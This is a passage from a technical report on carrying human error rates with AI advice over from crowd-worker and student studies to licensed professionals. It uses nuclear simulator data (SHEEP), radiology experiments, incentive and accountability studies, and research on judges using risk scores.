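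The radiologists resembled crowd workers in total accuracy, which puts no limit on *o* here, as with the hotel reviews. The first round's totals fit any *o* from 1, with a *u* of about 0.05, to 0, with a *u* of about 0.49. The radiologists must have rejected some right advice, but these figures don't show whether they resisted wrong advice better than crowd workers do. The individual decisions would show this, because the radiologists recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's.

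A majority vote among the AI-assisted radiologists could outperform the AI alone, which suggests that they did not all make the same mistakes. Skitka's student pairs gained nothing measurable from a second person, but they shared one set of controls, whereas the radiologists made separate decisions before anyone counted votes. A plant that wants a second operator to catch AI errors may benefit more if that person decides independently.

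### Who gains most from AI advice

Researchers can also ask whether the same traits predict who benefits from AI among lay people and professionals. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) tests a result from an earlier experiment he ran with Andrew Caplin and others on Prolific. Participants estimated the probability that the person in a photograph was over 21. Those who were less accurate without the AI gained more from it. Among people of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more.

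Calibration here means how close average confidence is to average accuracy. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 70% of the time has a gap of 10 points.

Martin applied the measures from the photograph experiment to existing data on 227 radiologists, rather than repeating the experiment with professionals. The radiologists had estimated the probabilities of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Of these, 68 assessed the same patients with and without AI, and the other 159 saw different patients in the two conditions. The average judgement of five expert radiologists served as the right answer for each finding.

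A radiologist who happens to do worse than usual without the AI will look both less able and more helped by it. To avoid this, Martin measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on all patients except the one whose improvement he was calculating.

Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists gained 0.69 percentage points less for each standard deviation of higher unaided accuracy, holding calibration constant, and 0.49 points more for each standard deviation of better calibration, holding accuracy constant. Both results were statistically significant, and the figures for the 68 radiologists were similar, at 0.57 and 0.52. A radiologist of average calibration but below-average accuracy could thus expect to gain about 1.2 points, while one of above-average accuracy might lose a fraction of a point.

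The two associations therefore run in the same direction in radiologists as in Prolific participants. This is encouraging, but the result for calibration is fairly fragile. It was not significant among the 159 radiologists alone, nor when Martin used a different standard measure of calibration. Without calibration in the model, accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and an earlier analysis of 140 radiologists in the same dataset found no consistent link between unaided performance and benefit from AI. Martin also co-authored the study whose result he was testing.

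The larger problem for an analyst is that a gain in accuracy is not the same as a low *o*, as the model of advice-taking in the previous section shows. Suppose two radiologists each adopt 30% of an AI's advice regardless of whether it is right, and the AI is right 92% of the time. Working alone, one radiologist is wrong in 12% of cases and the other in 8%.

| Radiologist | Error rate alone | Error rate with AI | Gain | *o* |
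|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 12% | 10.8% | 1.2 points | 0.38 |
| More accurate | 8% | 8% | None | 0.36 |

The less accurate radiologist gains more from the AI and also makes slightly more errors when it is wrong. Even if Martin's result held in every profession, it would not show that the people who benefit most from AI are better at catching its mistakes.

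## Finding a conversion factor between novices and licensed operators

The expertise ratio is the lay or student error rate divided by the professional error rate on the same task. If this ratio were always three, an analyst could measure the novice error rate and divide by three to estimate the professional one. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and Chosun University in South Korea have tried to measure the ratio for reactor operation in SHEEP (Simplified Human Error Experimental Program), the programme that produced the laboratory's student data. The participants received no AI advice, so the ratios apply to ordinary reactor tasks.

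### Students and operators on two simulators

*Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 operators from Korean nuclear plants with 36 nuclear engineering students from Chosun University. Some participants used Rancor, a simplified simulator that runs on a laptop and imitates the main features of a plant. The others used the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which models a Westinghouse reactor with more complicated systems, screens and procedures. *INL's Human Reliability Analysis Data Collection Based on the SHEEP Framework* (Park, 2022) gives the split as 20 operators and 20 students on Rancor, and 16 of each on CNS. Because different people used each simulator, any comparison between the simulators also compares different groups of participants.

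The Rancor experiment is the better documented of the two. *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) lists the 20 operators, who had between 3 and 36 years of experience. The students had taken courses in reactor theory, reactor control and simulator operation. The students trained on Rancor for about three hours and the operators for about two. Each participant then worked alone, with paper procedures, through three normal operations, such as a start-up, and three faults, such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

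Two cameras recorded the screen and the procedures, and analysts compared what each participant did with what the procedure required. Any departure counted as an error, even if the participant corrected it later. Skipping a task was an error of omission, and doing it wrongly, for instance with the wrong control or too early, was an error of commission. Both terms are broader here than in Skitka's experiments, where both kinds of error came from relying on an aid.

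On Rancor, the mean error rate was 0.00947 for students and 0.00594 for operators, a ratio of 1.6. On CNS, the rates were 0.01679 and 0.00507, a ratio of 3.3. The groups differed significantly on both simulators (p = 0.046 on Rancor and 0.001 on CNS), and the size of the gap depended on the simulator (interaction p = 0.021). Yang and colleagues concluded that the harder simulator, CNS, raised the students' error rate but did not affect the operators'.

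### Why the ratios agree better than the rates

Park and colleagues published the raw counts in their 2024 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so an analyst can recompute the rates by dividing total errors by total opportunities.

| Simulator and method | Students | Operators | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor, published mean | 0.00947 | 0.00594 | 1.6 |
| Rancor, pooled counts | 78 of 8,307 (0.0094) | 54 of 8,368 (0.0065) | 1.5 |
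| CNS, published mean | 0.01679 | 0.00507 | 3.3 |
| CNS, pooled counts | 86 of 9,048 (0.0095) | 28 of 9,360 (0.0030) | 3.2 |

The ratios barely change, but the published CNS rates are about 70% to 80% higher than the pooled ones, probably because of how the researchers averaged. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) explains that they calculated an error rate for each scenario by dividing its errors by its tasks. Averaging these rates gives a short scenario as much weight as a long one.

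Suppose operators make one error in a scenario of 100 tasks and one in a scenario of 20. The average of the two error rates is 0.03, but the pooled rate is 2/120, or about 0.017. If students make three errors in each scenario, their average rate is 0.09 and their pooled rate is 0.05. The students' rate is three times the operators' rate by either method, because the short scenario inflates both groups' averages by the same factor. The factors won't match exactly in real data, but students and operators faced the same scenarios, so most of the distortion should cancel.

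The pooled counts change the explanation for the gap. The published means show that students got worse on the harder simulator, CNS, while operators stayed about the same. The pooled counts show that students had almost the same error rate on both simulators, while operators made fewer than half as many errors per opportunity on CNS as on Rancor. According to Park's slides, the operators were licensed for Westinghouse-type plants, which CNS models, so they may have done better on CNS because more of their knowledge applied. The larger ratio on CNS is well supported, but it could reflect either the students' difficulty with a complex system or the operators' familiarity with it.

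Both ratios are also fairly imprecise. If every error were independent, the pooled counts would give 95% confidence intervals of about 1.0 to 2.1 for Rancor and 2.1 to 4.9 for CNS. The true intervals are probably wider, because a few people may have made many of the errors. Park's slides, from an earlier stage of the analysis, list 80 student errors and 29 operator errors on CNS, which would make the ratio 2.9 instead of 3.3, a small difference given the uncertainty.

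### Ratios for particular tasks

An overall ratio combines tasks on which students and operators are equally reliable with tasks on which their reliability differs greatly. The table gives errors and opportunities for error for five of the task types in the NRC report. Its last column comes from HuREX, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's collection of records from licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which replicate a plant's whole control room.

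| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | CNS, students | CNS, operators | Full-scope, operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an indicator | 6 of 1,370 | 0 of 1,417 | 22 of 1,754 | 10 of 1,786 | 19 of 9,572 |
| Move to another procedure step | 9 of 993 | 15 of 982 | 28 of 2,958 | 6 of 3,038 | 4 of 71 |
| Identify the plant's overall status | Not measured | Not measured | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 197 |
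| Set a simple control, such as open or closed | 2 of 1,342 | 2 of 1,323 | 9 of 963 | 8 of 1,041 | 37 of 2,762 |
| Control a changing process | 22 of 44 | 15 of 43 | 5 of 118 | 1 of 128 | 29 of 556 |

Students were about as reliable as operators at setting a simple control, with ratios of 1.0 on Rancor and 1.2 on CNS. This is unsurprising, since closing a valve on a screen takes little knowledge of reactors when the procedure specifies which valve to close.

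Identifying the plant's status requires much more knowledge, and there the students erred on 30% of opportunities while the operators made no errors, so the ratio of their error rates is infinite and no use to an analyst. Park and colleagues handle zero counts with a standard Bayesian calculation that, in effect, adds half an error and one opportunity to each group. This gives rates of 0.31 and 0.016, a ratio of 19. With only 30 opportunities per group, the true ratio could be as low as about 3 or far higher than 19. Still, an analyst who applied the overall CNS ratio of 3.2 to the students' 30% would predict an operator error rate of about 9%, compared with one error in 197 in the full-scope records.

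Operators did worse than students at moving between procedure steps on Rancor, with a student-to-operator error ratio of 0.6. Most of the difference came from omissions: operators made nine and students made two. Operators may have followed habits from their own plants where Rancor's procedures differed, though the counts can't confirm this. With only 24 errors in total, the difference could also be due to chance. On CNS, students did worse on the same type of task, with a ratio of 4.8.

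This variation matters for AI advice because deciding whether a recommendation is right is more like identifying the plant's status than setting a valve. If that comparison holds, the overall ratio understates how much an operator's knowledge helps. But identification has the fewest opportunities of any task in the table.

### Whether people correct their own errors

Risk assessments usually concern uncorrected errors, but SHEEP's main counts also include errors that participants noticed and fixed. Park and colleagues counted the corrections separately for all errors except unguided actions, which are actions that no procedure called for.

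| Simulator | Errors students corrected | Errors operators corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor | 6 of 68 | 12 of 52 |
| CNS | 0 of 82 | 3 of 27 |

Operators corrected more of their own errors than novices did, so the expertise ratio is higher when only uncorrected errors count. For these categories, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 1.6 on Rancor and from 3.1 to 3.5 on CNS.

Participants made some corrections within seconds, when they looked again at the screen or procedure. They made others, including all three on CNS, only when a later step repeated the task or involved a system that the error had affected. Park and colleagues suggest that the CNS corrections may have depended more on how often the procedure returned to the same system than on the operators' expertise. An AI recommendation that appears once and leads straight to an action would give an operator fewer chances to notice an error.

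Crews using a full-scope simulator of a digital control room corrected 65 of 251 errors (26%), only slightly more than the 23% corrected by operators working alone on Rancor. Crew members can also catch each other's mistakes, but the small difference does not show that this helps little, because the full-scope simulator is harder to use.

### When the simulator matters more than the person

For some tasks, changing the simulator affected error rates more than replacing operators with students. When controlling a changing process, operators made errors in 35% of attempts on Rancor, 5% in full-scope simulators and less than 1% on CNS. Students made errors in 50% of attempts on Rancor, 1.4 times the operators' rate there. The operators' own rate was 6.7 times as high on Rancor as in full-scope simulators.

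An analyst who had only the students' 50% and the Rancor ratio would estimate an operator error rate of 35%. That would be right for operators on Rancor but nearly seven times too high for operators in a realistic control room. The expertise ratio corrects only for the difference between students and operators, so the analyst also needs a correction for the difference between Rancor and a control room. An analyst who converts crowd workers' error rate on a web page into an operator rate needs a similar second correction before applying it to a control room.

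Overall rates can hide such differences, so a close match doesn't establish that a laptop simulator such as Rancor is an adequate substitute for a full-scope one. Operators on full-scope simulators made 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities, a rate of 0.0059, which is close to the pooled 0.0065 for operators on Rancor. But omissions made up 69% of the full-scope errors and only 30% of the operators' errors on Rancor. When Park, Boring and colleagues compared individual task types in *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants*, the rates differed by factors of up to about sixty.

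The researchers offer two explanations for these differences. The first is that people have less to forget on a simpler system, which would reduce omissions. The second is that Rancor's procedures contained more instructions to move to another step, which created more opportunities for rule violations. Many of the commissions on Rancor were such violations. For example, two students and an operator went on to the next step before reactivity had reached the required 20%. For tasks involving procedures, the researchers had to take their full-scope figures from older, analogue control rooms, because SHEEP's participants worked from paper and operators in digital control rooms do not.

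One response is to compare tasks by complexity instead of by name. *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2022) scores procedural tasks with TACOM, which combines the number of actions, amount of information, logical structure, knowledge required and difficulty of deciding. TACOM gives a single number that researchers can relate to error data, unlike the scheme Salimzadeh and colleagues used for AI studies.

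In curves fitted to 187 data points from Rancor, the chance of an error on a task increased about threefold as the task's complexity score rose from 4 to 5. In a curve from full-scope simulator records, it increased about 2.5-fold. Students' and operators' curves on Rancor were almost identical, which supports using students to learn how errors increase with complexity, at least on a simple simulator.

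This evidence gives weaker support for using students to estimate the error rate itself. The curves show the chance of at least one error in a procedural task, whereas an error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities. The curves also agreed much better for errors of commission than for errors of omission, where the effect of complexity depended on who did the task and which simulator they used. An AI system that fails to raise an alarm can lead the operator to omit a needed action, so the curves are least reliable for the type of error most relevant to studying such failures.

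### What practice does to the ratio

The ratio can also change within a few weeks, as students learn. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2023), 16 nuclear engineering students did four trials on Rancor, about two weeks apart, completing four of the ten available scenarios each time. The operators' figures come from the earlier Rancor experiment.

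| Measure | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.0236 | 0.0125 | 0.0075 | 0.0067 | 0.0059 |
| Ratio to the operators' rate | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Seconds per task | 9.20 | 8.15 | 7.76 | 6.49 | 4.78 |

By the fourth trial, the students were nearly as accurate as the operators, though still slower. The researchers note that the students' error rate no longer differed significantly from the operators' from the second trial onwards. The second-trial result is weak evidence that the students had caught up in accuracy, because there were only 16 of them and their error rate was still twice the operators'. The third and fourth trials are better evidence.

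The comparison also favours the students because they had more practice. The operators trained on Rancor for two hours and ran six scenarios each, while the students had run 16 by the end and must have repeated some. Operators might also have improved with the same practice. In two months the students became skilled at Rancor's scenarios, which is only part of what a licensed operator knows. Nobody repeated the experiment on CNS, where the operators had the larger advantage.

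These students also began surprisingly poorly. The 20 students in the original Rancor experiment had an error rate of 0.0095 and took about 5.1 seconds per task. The practice group began with more than twice that error rate and still needed 6.5 seconds per task after four trials, although both groups came from the same department and had taken similar courses. Differences in training or in how the researchers measured performance may explain some of the gap, but the comparison shows that two samples of students can give quite different ratios against the same operators.

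The practice group's self-ratings did not match their performance. In the first trial, they scored 28.9 on a questionnaire about how well they understood the situation, compared with 20.2 for the operators, but made four times as many errors per task. Yang and colleagues suspect overconfidence. In the original experiment, however, students rated their understanding slightly lower than operators rated theirs. An analyst should not use self-ratings to judge how close a novice group has come to professional skill.

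The results suggest that a crowd study that trains participants until their errors level off will probably give a better starting point than one that tests them straight after a tutorial. The analyst should then use a smaller ratio than for beginners, because practice has already removed some of the difference between the participants and licensed operators.

### How the ratios compare with multipliers for inexperience

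HRA methods such as SPAR-H and HEART already contain similar conversion factors, because their performance shaping factors can include inexperience. To convert from novices to operators, an analyst would divide by the multiplier for inexperience instead of multiplying by it.

The multipliers may be no better founded than SHEEP's ratios. Park and colleagues explain that the multipliers may come from expert judgement or simulator studies. SPAR-H also draws on an older dataset, compiled between the early 1960s and early 1980s, mostly from experience outside the nuclear industry. The HUNTER report by Park and colleagues therefore presents the Rancor experiment partly as an empirical test of the experience factor in HRA.

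SHEEP doesn't provide a single value to test a multiplier against. A multiplier of 3 would be close to the overall ratio on CNS, twice the overall ratio on Rancor, and too high for setting a simple control on either. A multiplier of 10 would exceed every overall ratio in the programme, including the 4.0 from the first practice trial, but might still be too low for identifying the plant's status. These comparisons suggest that a multiplier for inexperience should depend on how much knowledge the task requires, and that analysts should be wary of using one value for all tasks.

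HRA methods assess people who do the job, so even their least experienced category presumably describes someone with some training. A crowd worker who has read a tutorial may be far outside that category. Before dividing a crowd study's error rate by an inexperience multiplier, the analyst should check the method's documentation to see which two levels of experience the multiplier compares.

High error rates also limit how large the ratio between novices and operators can be. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment had an *o* of 0.50, so no comparison group could have erred more than twice as often. SHEEP's overall ratios come from error rates of around 1%, where this limit doesn't matter in practice, but the values of *o* in studies of AI advice often lie between 0.25 and 0.65. A ratio of 3.2 from rare procedural errors may therefore be too large for the acceptance of wrong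 advice, even if the difference in skill is the same.

### From nuclear students to crowd workers

SHEEP's students knew much more about reactors than a typical Prolific participant. On tasks that depend on such knowledge, crowd workers would probably make more errors than the students did, so the ratio of crowd workers' error rates to operators' would be larger. On tasks that anyone can learn in a few minutes, the ratio might still be close to 1. The programme has no lay group, so it has not measured the gap between crowd workers and nuclear students.

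A second limitation is that SHEEP's participants erred by departing from a correct procedure, whereas people who receive wrong AI advice err by following it. Someone who carries out instructions exactly would do well in SHEEP but could do badly with a faulty adviser. Years of disciplined procedure use may therefore reduce operators' errors on tasks like SHEEP's more than their errors when AI advice is wrong.

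In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had a much lower *u* than other doctors but only a somewhat lower *o*, which supports treating the two separately. SHEEP's overall ratios are probably more relevant to *u* than to *o*, because following a correct procedure resembles following correct advice.

SHEEP does include one comparison involving automation. In some Rancor start-ups, participants moved the control rods themselves, and in others they set a target and the simulator moved the rods. Park and colleagues estimate that students' error rate was about four times as high on the automated tasks as on the manual ones. For operators it was 1.7 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automation raised the reactor's power, although the procedure required them to keep it below 399°C.

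This looks more like automation bias than anything else in the programme does, and Park and colleagues suggest that adequate expertise may prevent the problem. But the evidence is thin. The students' result met only a 90% confidence level, and each start-up scenario had 15 people from each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect among operators. The rod control also made no recommendations. The experiment tested whether people keep monitoring a reactor while a machine does part of the work, and an analyst would need a different experiment to find out how often people follow the machine when it is wrong.

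## Adjusting for incentives, stakes and accountability

Operators usually have more to lose than crowd workers, which may be a reason to lower a crowd study's *o*. Having more to lose can mean stronger incentives, higher stakes or greater accountability, and these may affect *o* differently.

| Difference | What an operator faces | What a crowd study can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for accuracy | Usually a salary that doesn't change with each decision | Vary it directly, with bonuses and penalties |
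| Consequences for other people | Injury, damage or a missed disease | Describe them, but nobody gets hurt |
| Accountability | Explaining the decision to a supervisor, regulator or court | Announce an interview, though the interviewer has no power over the participant's career |

Accountability also differs from responsibility. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) describes responsibility as an obligation set in advance and accountability as a readiness to explain what one did. An operator is responsible for watching the coolant temperature, and is accountable if an inspector will later ask why they did not act on a high reading.

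### How crowd studies pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowd studies of AI-assisted decisions published up to November 2023. Of these papers, 83 described base pay, 52 described bonuses, and 47 described both. That leaves 36 that described only base pay, although the review gives 41 in one place. Eight papers did not mention incentives.

Most bonuses rewarded accuracy, but their rules differed widely. One study paid $1, plus $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of answers right. Another added 5 cents for each correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one. A third picked one decision at random and paid $1 if it was correct.

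These rules give people different incentives to check advice. Under the 65% rule, a participant whose AI was right 80% of the time could accept all the advice without reading it and still collect the $5. Under the second rule, each wrong answer earns 7 cents less than a right one. An analyst should therefore work out what a participant would have earned by accepting every recommendation. If that is the full bonus, a high *o* may just mean that participants knew they wouldn't earn more by checking.

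Researchers mostly set payment amounts by rule of thumb. A few cited the minimum wage or the platform's advice, and only a couple took their payout rule from earlier research. In five of the 97 papers, the researchers discussed how they explained the payment scheme to participants. In one study, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. The promise matters more to an analyst than the actual payment because participants acted on what they had been promised.

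In 36 papers, researchers gave a purpose for their incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic. In one paper, the aim was to "simulate stakes", which assumes that a bonus can substitute for consequences. Only 12 papers discussed whether incentives had affected the results.

### Paying people to catch the AI's errors

A bonus rewards checking only to the extent that the advice may be wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs a participant *L* in lost pay, and checking reveals a wrong recommendation with probability *d*. For someone who would otherwise accept the advice, checking a case is worth on average:

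(1 − *a*)·*d*·*L*

If the AI is right 80% of the time and a check always works, the 7-cent difference makes each check worth an average of 1.4 cents. At half a minute per check, the participant earns an extra $1.68 an hour by checking. If the AI is right 99% of the time, this drops to about 8 cents an hour. A crowd study with a very accurate AI and an ordinary bonus therefore gives participants almost no financial reason to check.

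*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested whether people respond to this sort of calculation. Participants from Prolific looked for the way out of large mazes, each with four possible exits, while an AI suggested one. They could check the suggestion by tracing the path, but that took time and effort.

In the payment experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The design implies that the AI was wrong on 4 of 16 mazes, presumably two in each half. A participant who accepted every AI answer would then have lost 2 cents in the low-paid half and $1.00 in the high-paid half. The usual payment in this series of experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, so a dollar was a meaningful amount.

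Participants accepted wrong advice less often when the bonus was higher. The estimated difference was 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46), in the statistical model's units rather than percentage points. If those units are log-odds, a common choice for accept-or-reject decisions, an *o* of 0.50 at the low bonus would fall to about 0.28 at the high bonus, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.40.

Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path visibly crossed a wall. The estimated effect of the highlighting was 2.47, so making errors easier to see apparently had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50.

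Pay may well have a smaller effect at work than it did in the study. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered each participant both bonuses because they expected people to judge a payment against a reference point. Someone who has just been working for a cent may try unusually hard for 50 cents, and a salary offers no such contrast. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that raising the stakes of a task could work like raising the bonus, but they didn't vary the stakes.

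The measure also differs slightly from *o*. It counts only people who chose the AI's wrong exit, whereas *o* would also include those who rejected that exit and picked another wrong one.

Kaur and colleagues cite a crowd study in which the amount at stake had no effect on lay people's trust in a model, at least over the limited range tested. This doesn't contradict the maze result, since people can trust a model equally at both rates of pay and still check it more when an error costs more.

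### Payments larger than a month's income

Fifty cents is small compared with what an operator could lose. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi at three levels of incentive: no payment for performance, standard laboratory payments, and payments 100 times the standard, worth more than a month's income.

The tasks measured four well-known errors of judgement, including base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something is, and anchoring, which means shifting an estimate towards a number one has just seen. With very high payments, students took 40% longer to respond, so they were evidently trying harder, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. The largest improvements came from relying less on intuition, and the payments did not come close to eliminating the bias on any task.

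These experiments studied biases in general, not AI advice, but the same biases could affect how people use that advice. For example, a person who forgets how rarely an AI errs is neglecting a base rate, and numerical advice can act as an anchor.

The Nairobi and maze results are compatible. A person who spends longer on a maze will eventually find the wall, but extra time may do little for someone who doesn't know how to combine two probabilities. In the formula above, higher stakes raise *L*, which makes checking more worthwhile, but they have much less effect on *d*, the chance that checking reveals the error.

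This puts a rough limit on how far an analyst can lower *o* because of stakes. In the earlier example, 20% of participants copied every recommendation, and removing them reduced *o* from 0.50 to 0.375. If high stakes made those copiers work like everyone else, but nobody became better at recognising wrong advice, *o* would also be 0.375. It could fall somewhat further if the other participants had been hurrying too. To go much lower, the analyst needs evidence that the operator can see the AI's errors by looking harder. For example, a radiologist who can't make out an abnormality behind the heart may still miss it on a second, more careful look.

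### Having to explain the decision

Accountability could reduce errors even when no money depends on the decision. Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation. In the first, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, participants monitored an automated system. Those who had to account for themselves missed fewer of the problems that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and followed fewer wrong instructions (commission errors). But in Skitka's crew experiment, briefing students about automation bias reduced only commission errors.

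*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another experiment, in which 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The error formula implies that the worse aid should produce 0.2 × (*o* − *u*) more errors per case if *o* and *u* are the same with both aids. No difference in errors would then mean that *o* equals *u*, so accountable students were no more likely to err after wrong advice than after right advice. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

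Wilkins tried to create accountability without an authority figure in the room, as an online study would have to. He told half of 40 participants that they would be interviewed after a computer simulation, and told the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly on 3 of 11 measures: the number of resources shared, the player's score and the automated agent's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The promise of an interview may therefore have had little to do with the result, since the participants who believed that nobody was recording their data may have stopped trying.

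Mosier and colleagues also varied accountability in their experiment with professional pilots, and it had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis.

Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert. Pilots may already expect to answer for anything they do in a cockpit, in which case the experimenters' instructions added little. An analyst could then argue that accountability had already lowered the pilots' error rate compared with that of crowd workers, but if so, it was not enough to prevent the engine shutdowns.

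How long the effect lasts is also unknown. Wilkins points out that most accountability experiments appear to have been short. An operator is accountable on every shift for years, and may get used to this or develop lasting habits of checking.

### Judges and the people who stand in for them

Some research on criminal courts directly challenges the use of crowd workers in place of professionals. Before a trial, a US judge decides whether to release the defendant, and may see a score that predicts how likely the defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date. In a typical crowdsourced study of this decision, Mechanical Turk workers read a few sentences about a case, see a score and decide what should happen.

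Ben Green and Yiling Chen published two papers of this kind in 2019. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) lists both among experiments in which people generally did better with AI than alone, but rarely better than the AI. An analyst who applied that pattern to a court would expect scores to make judges' predictions more accurate, and judges to lose some of the benefit by overruling accurate scores.

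Evidence from real courts makes the second prediction hard to interpret. In a 2019 study, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges sometimes use risk scores but also depart from them for reasons the scores leave out. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2020) summarises the study as finding that judges were consistently lenient when sentencing defendants aged 23 or younger, even though youth strongly predicts rearrest. This finding is about sentencing, but a judge could have the same reason for leniency when deciding on pretrial release.

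Suppose an algorithm rates 100 young defendants as high risk, and 60 of them would be arrested again if released. A judge releases all 100 because it seems unfair to count their youth against them. If a researcher scores these decisions as predictions, the judge's *u* is 1 and *o* is 0, because the judge rejected all the advice, right and wrong. But the judge may have believed every score. A crowd worker who earns a bonus for accurate predictions has no reason to reject advice they believe.

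Courts also lack the complete outcome data that a census file provides. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have been arrested again if released. Researchers can measure how risk scores change judges' decisions by showing the scores in randomly chosen cases, but they can't directly count how often judges accepted a wrong high-risk score.

Lurie and Mulligan argue that what crowd workers do in these experiments is "almost certainly not what judges do in practice". Crowd workers lack judges' education, training and professional identity, and they don't work inside a court with its own routines and hierarchy. In fieldwork, Angèle Christin found judges resisting risk tools because they felt the tools did not capture professional judgement and were wary of opaque commercial products. The experiments also present the risk score as a main basis for the decision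 and treat accurate prediction as the decision's purpose, whereas a judge may put justice first.

Their objection is partly ethical. Replacing judges with crowd workers makes research faster and cheaper, but the results may influence policies that affect defendants' lives. They compare this to drug trials that recruited only men because including women was more complicated.

In a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, factors such as a defendant's prior record influenced judges when they evaluated short written cases. In court, the same judges almost exclusively followed the district attorney's bail recommendation. A written experiment would therefore not have shown how judges decide in court, even with real judges as participants. The radiologists who diagnosed X-rays on a web page in Gaube and colleagues' experiment may likewise decide differently at work.

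Lurie and Mulligan have weaker support for their claim that professionals defer less to machine advice in particular. They cite Logg and colleagues, but the national security professionals in that research discounted human advice too, and the British general practitioners gave a cancer risk calculator considerable weight. Lurie and Mulligan also don't cite an experiment that gave judges and crowd workers the same cases and scores. They give good reasons to expect the two groups to differ, but don't show by how much, or even whether judges' *o* would be higher or lower.

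Crowd studies may still be useful for finding general mechanisms, even if they can't predict what a judge will do. The maze experiments suggest that people accept more wrong advice when checking takes more effort. Judges have norms and training that maze participants lack, but their time is also limited, so they would probably accept more wrong advice from a tool whose errors are hard to find.

The paired experiments in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* give this reply some support, because students and commercial pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors. But accountability imposed by experimenters seemed to help undergraduates in the combat task and had no significant effect on pilots. A mechanism can therefore exist in both groups but be much weaker, or already at its limit, in one of them.

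The objection about judges' values applies less to a control room, because a steam generator tube is either leaking or not, and a supervisor has no equivalent of a judge's leniency towards the young. Operators may still depart from advice for reasons other than accuracy. For example, an operator may shut down when the AI recommends continuing, because a needless shutdown is safer than a missed leak. An analyst should ask about such reasons before counting these decisions as errors. The objection about the workplace applies in full, since operators also work among people who make recommendations and later ask questions.

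### When following the AI is easier to defend

People who must justify a decision may choose the option that is easiest to defend. An operator who accepts wrong advice can say that the approved system recommended it, but one who overrides correct advice has to explain why they thought they knew better. Judges who almost always follow the district attorney may do so for the same reason, though they may also believe that the attorney knows the case better.

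Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make a related argument about managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Greater accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but trying to anticipate what a third party wants can make decisions worse. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock that found accountability most beneficial when people didn't know who their audience was. Operators usually know who will judge their decisions and can guess what their managers think of the AI.

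A simple model shows how blame could change *o*. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is right. Let *A* be the blame for accepting wrong advice and *R* the blame for rejecting right advice. The expected blame is (1 − *p*)·*A* for accepting and *p*·*R* for rejecting, so an operator who wants to avoid blame accepts whenever:

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice bring equal blame, the operator accepts advice that has more than a 50% chance of being right. If rejecting right advice brings four times as much blame, that threshold falls to 20%. An operator who sees a contradictory reading and gives the AI only a 30% chance of being right would still follow it. This raises *o* and lowers *u*, even though the operator has checked carefully and correctly suspects an error. If accepting wrong advice brings four times as much blame,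 the threshold rises to 80%, so *o* falls and *u* rises.

None of the experiments above measured this effect in professionals. The payment results come from crowd workers and students. Of the three differences, the experiments varied only accountability among professionals, in the pilot experiment, and it had no significant effect. None of these experiments varied the real consequences for other people, and doing so would rarely be ethical. The 44 articles on experts that Buschmeyer and colleagues reviewed are of limited help because the review examined the effects of the AI's accuracy and explanations, and excluded studies of people who make decisions in groups.

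An analyst can still find out whether operators at a particular plant are more likely to be blamed for overriding the AI or for accepting its advice. Operating rules may require a written justification for overriding the AI but none for accepting its advice, and incident reports may show whom managers blamed in the past. If overriding is harder to defend, the analyst should not treat high stakes as a reason to lower *o*, and should include a case in which *o* is higher than in the crowd study.

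## Deciding which parts of a result may be carried over

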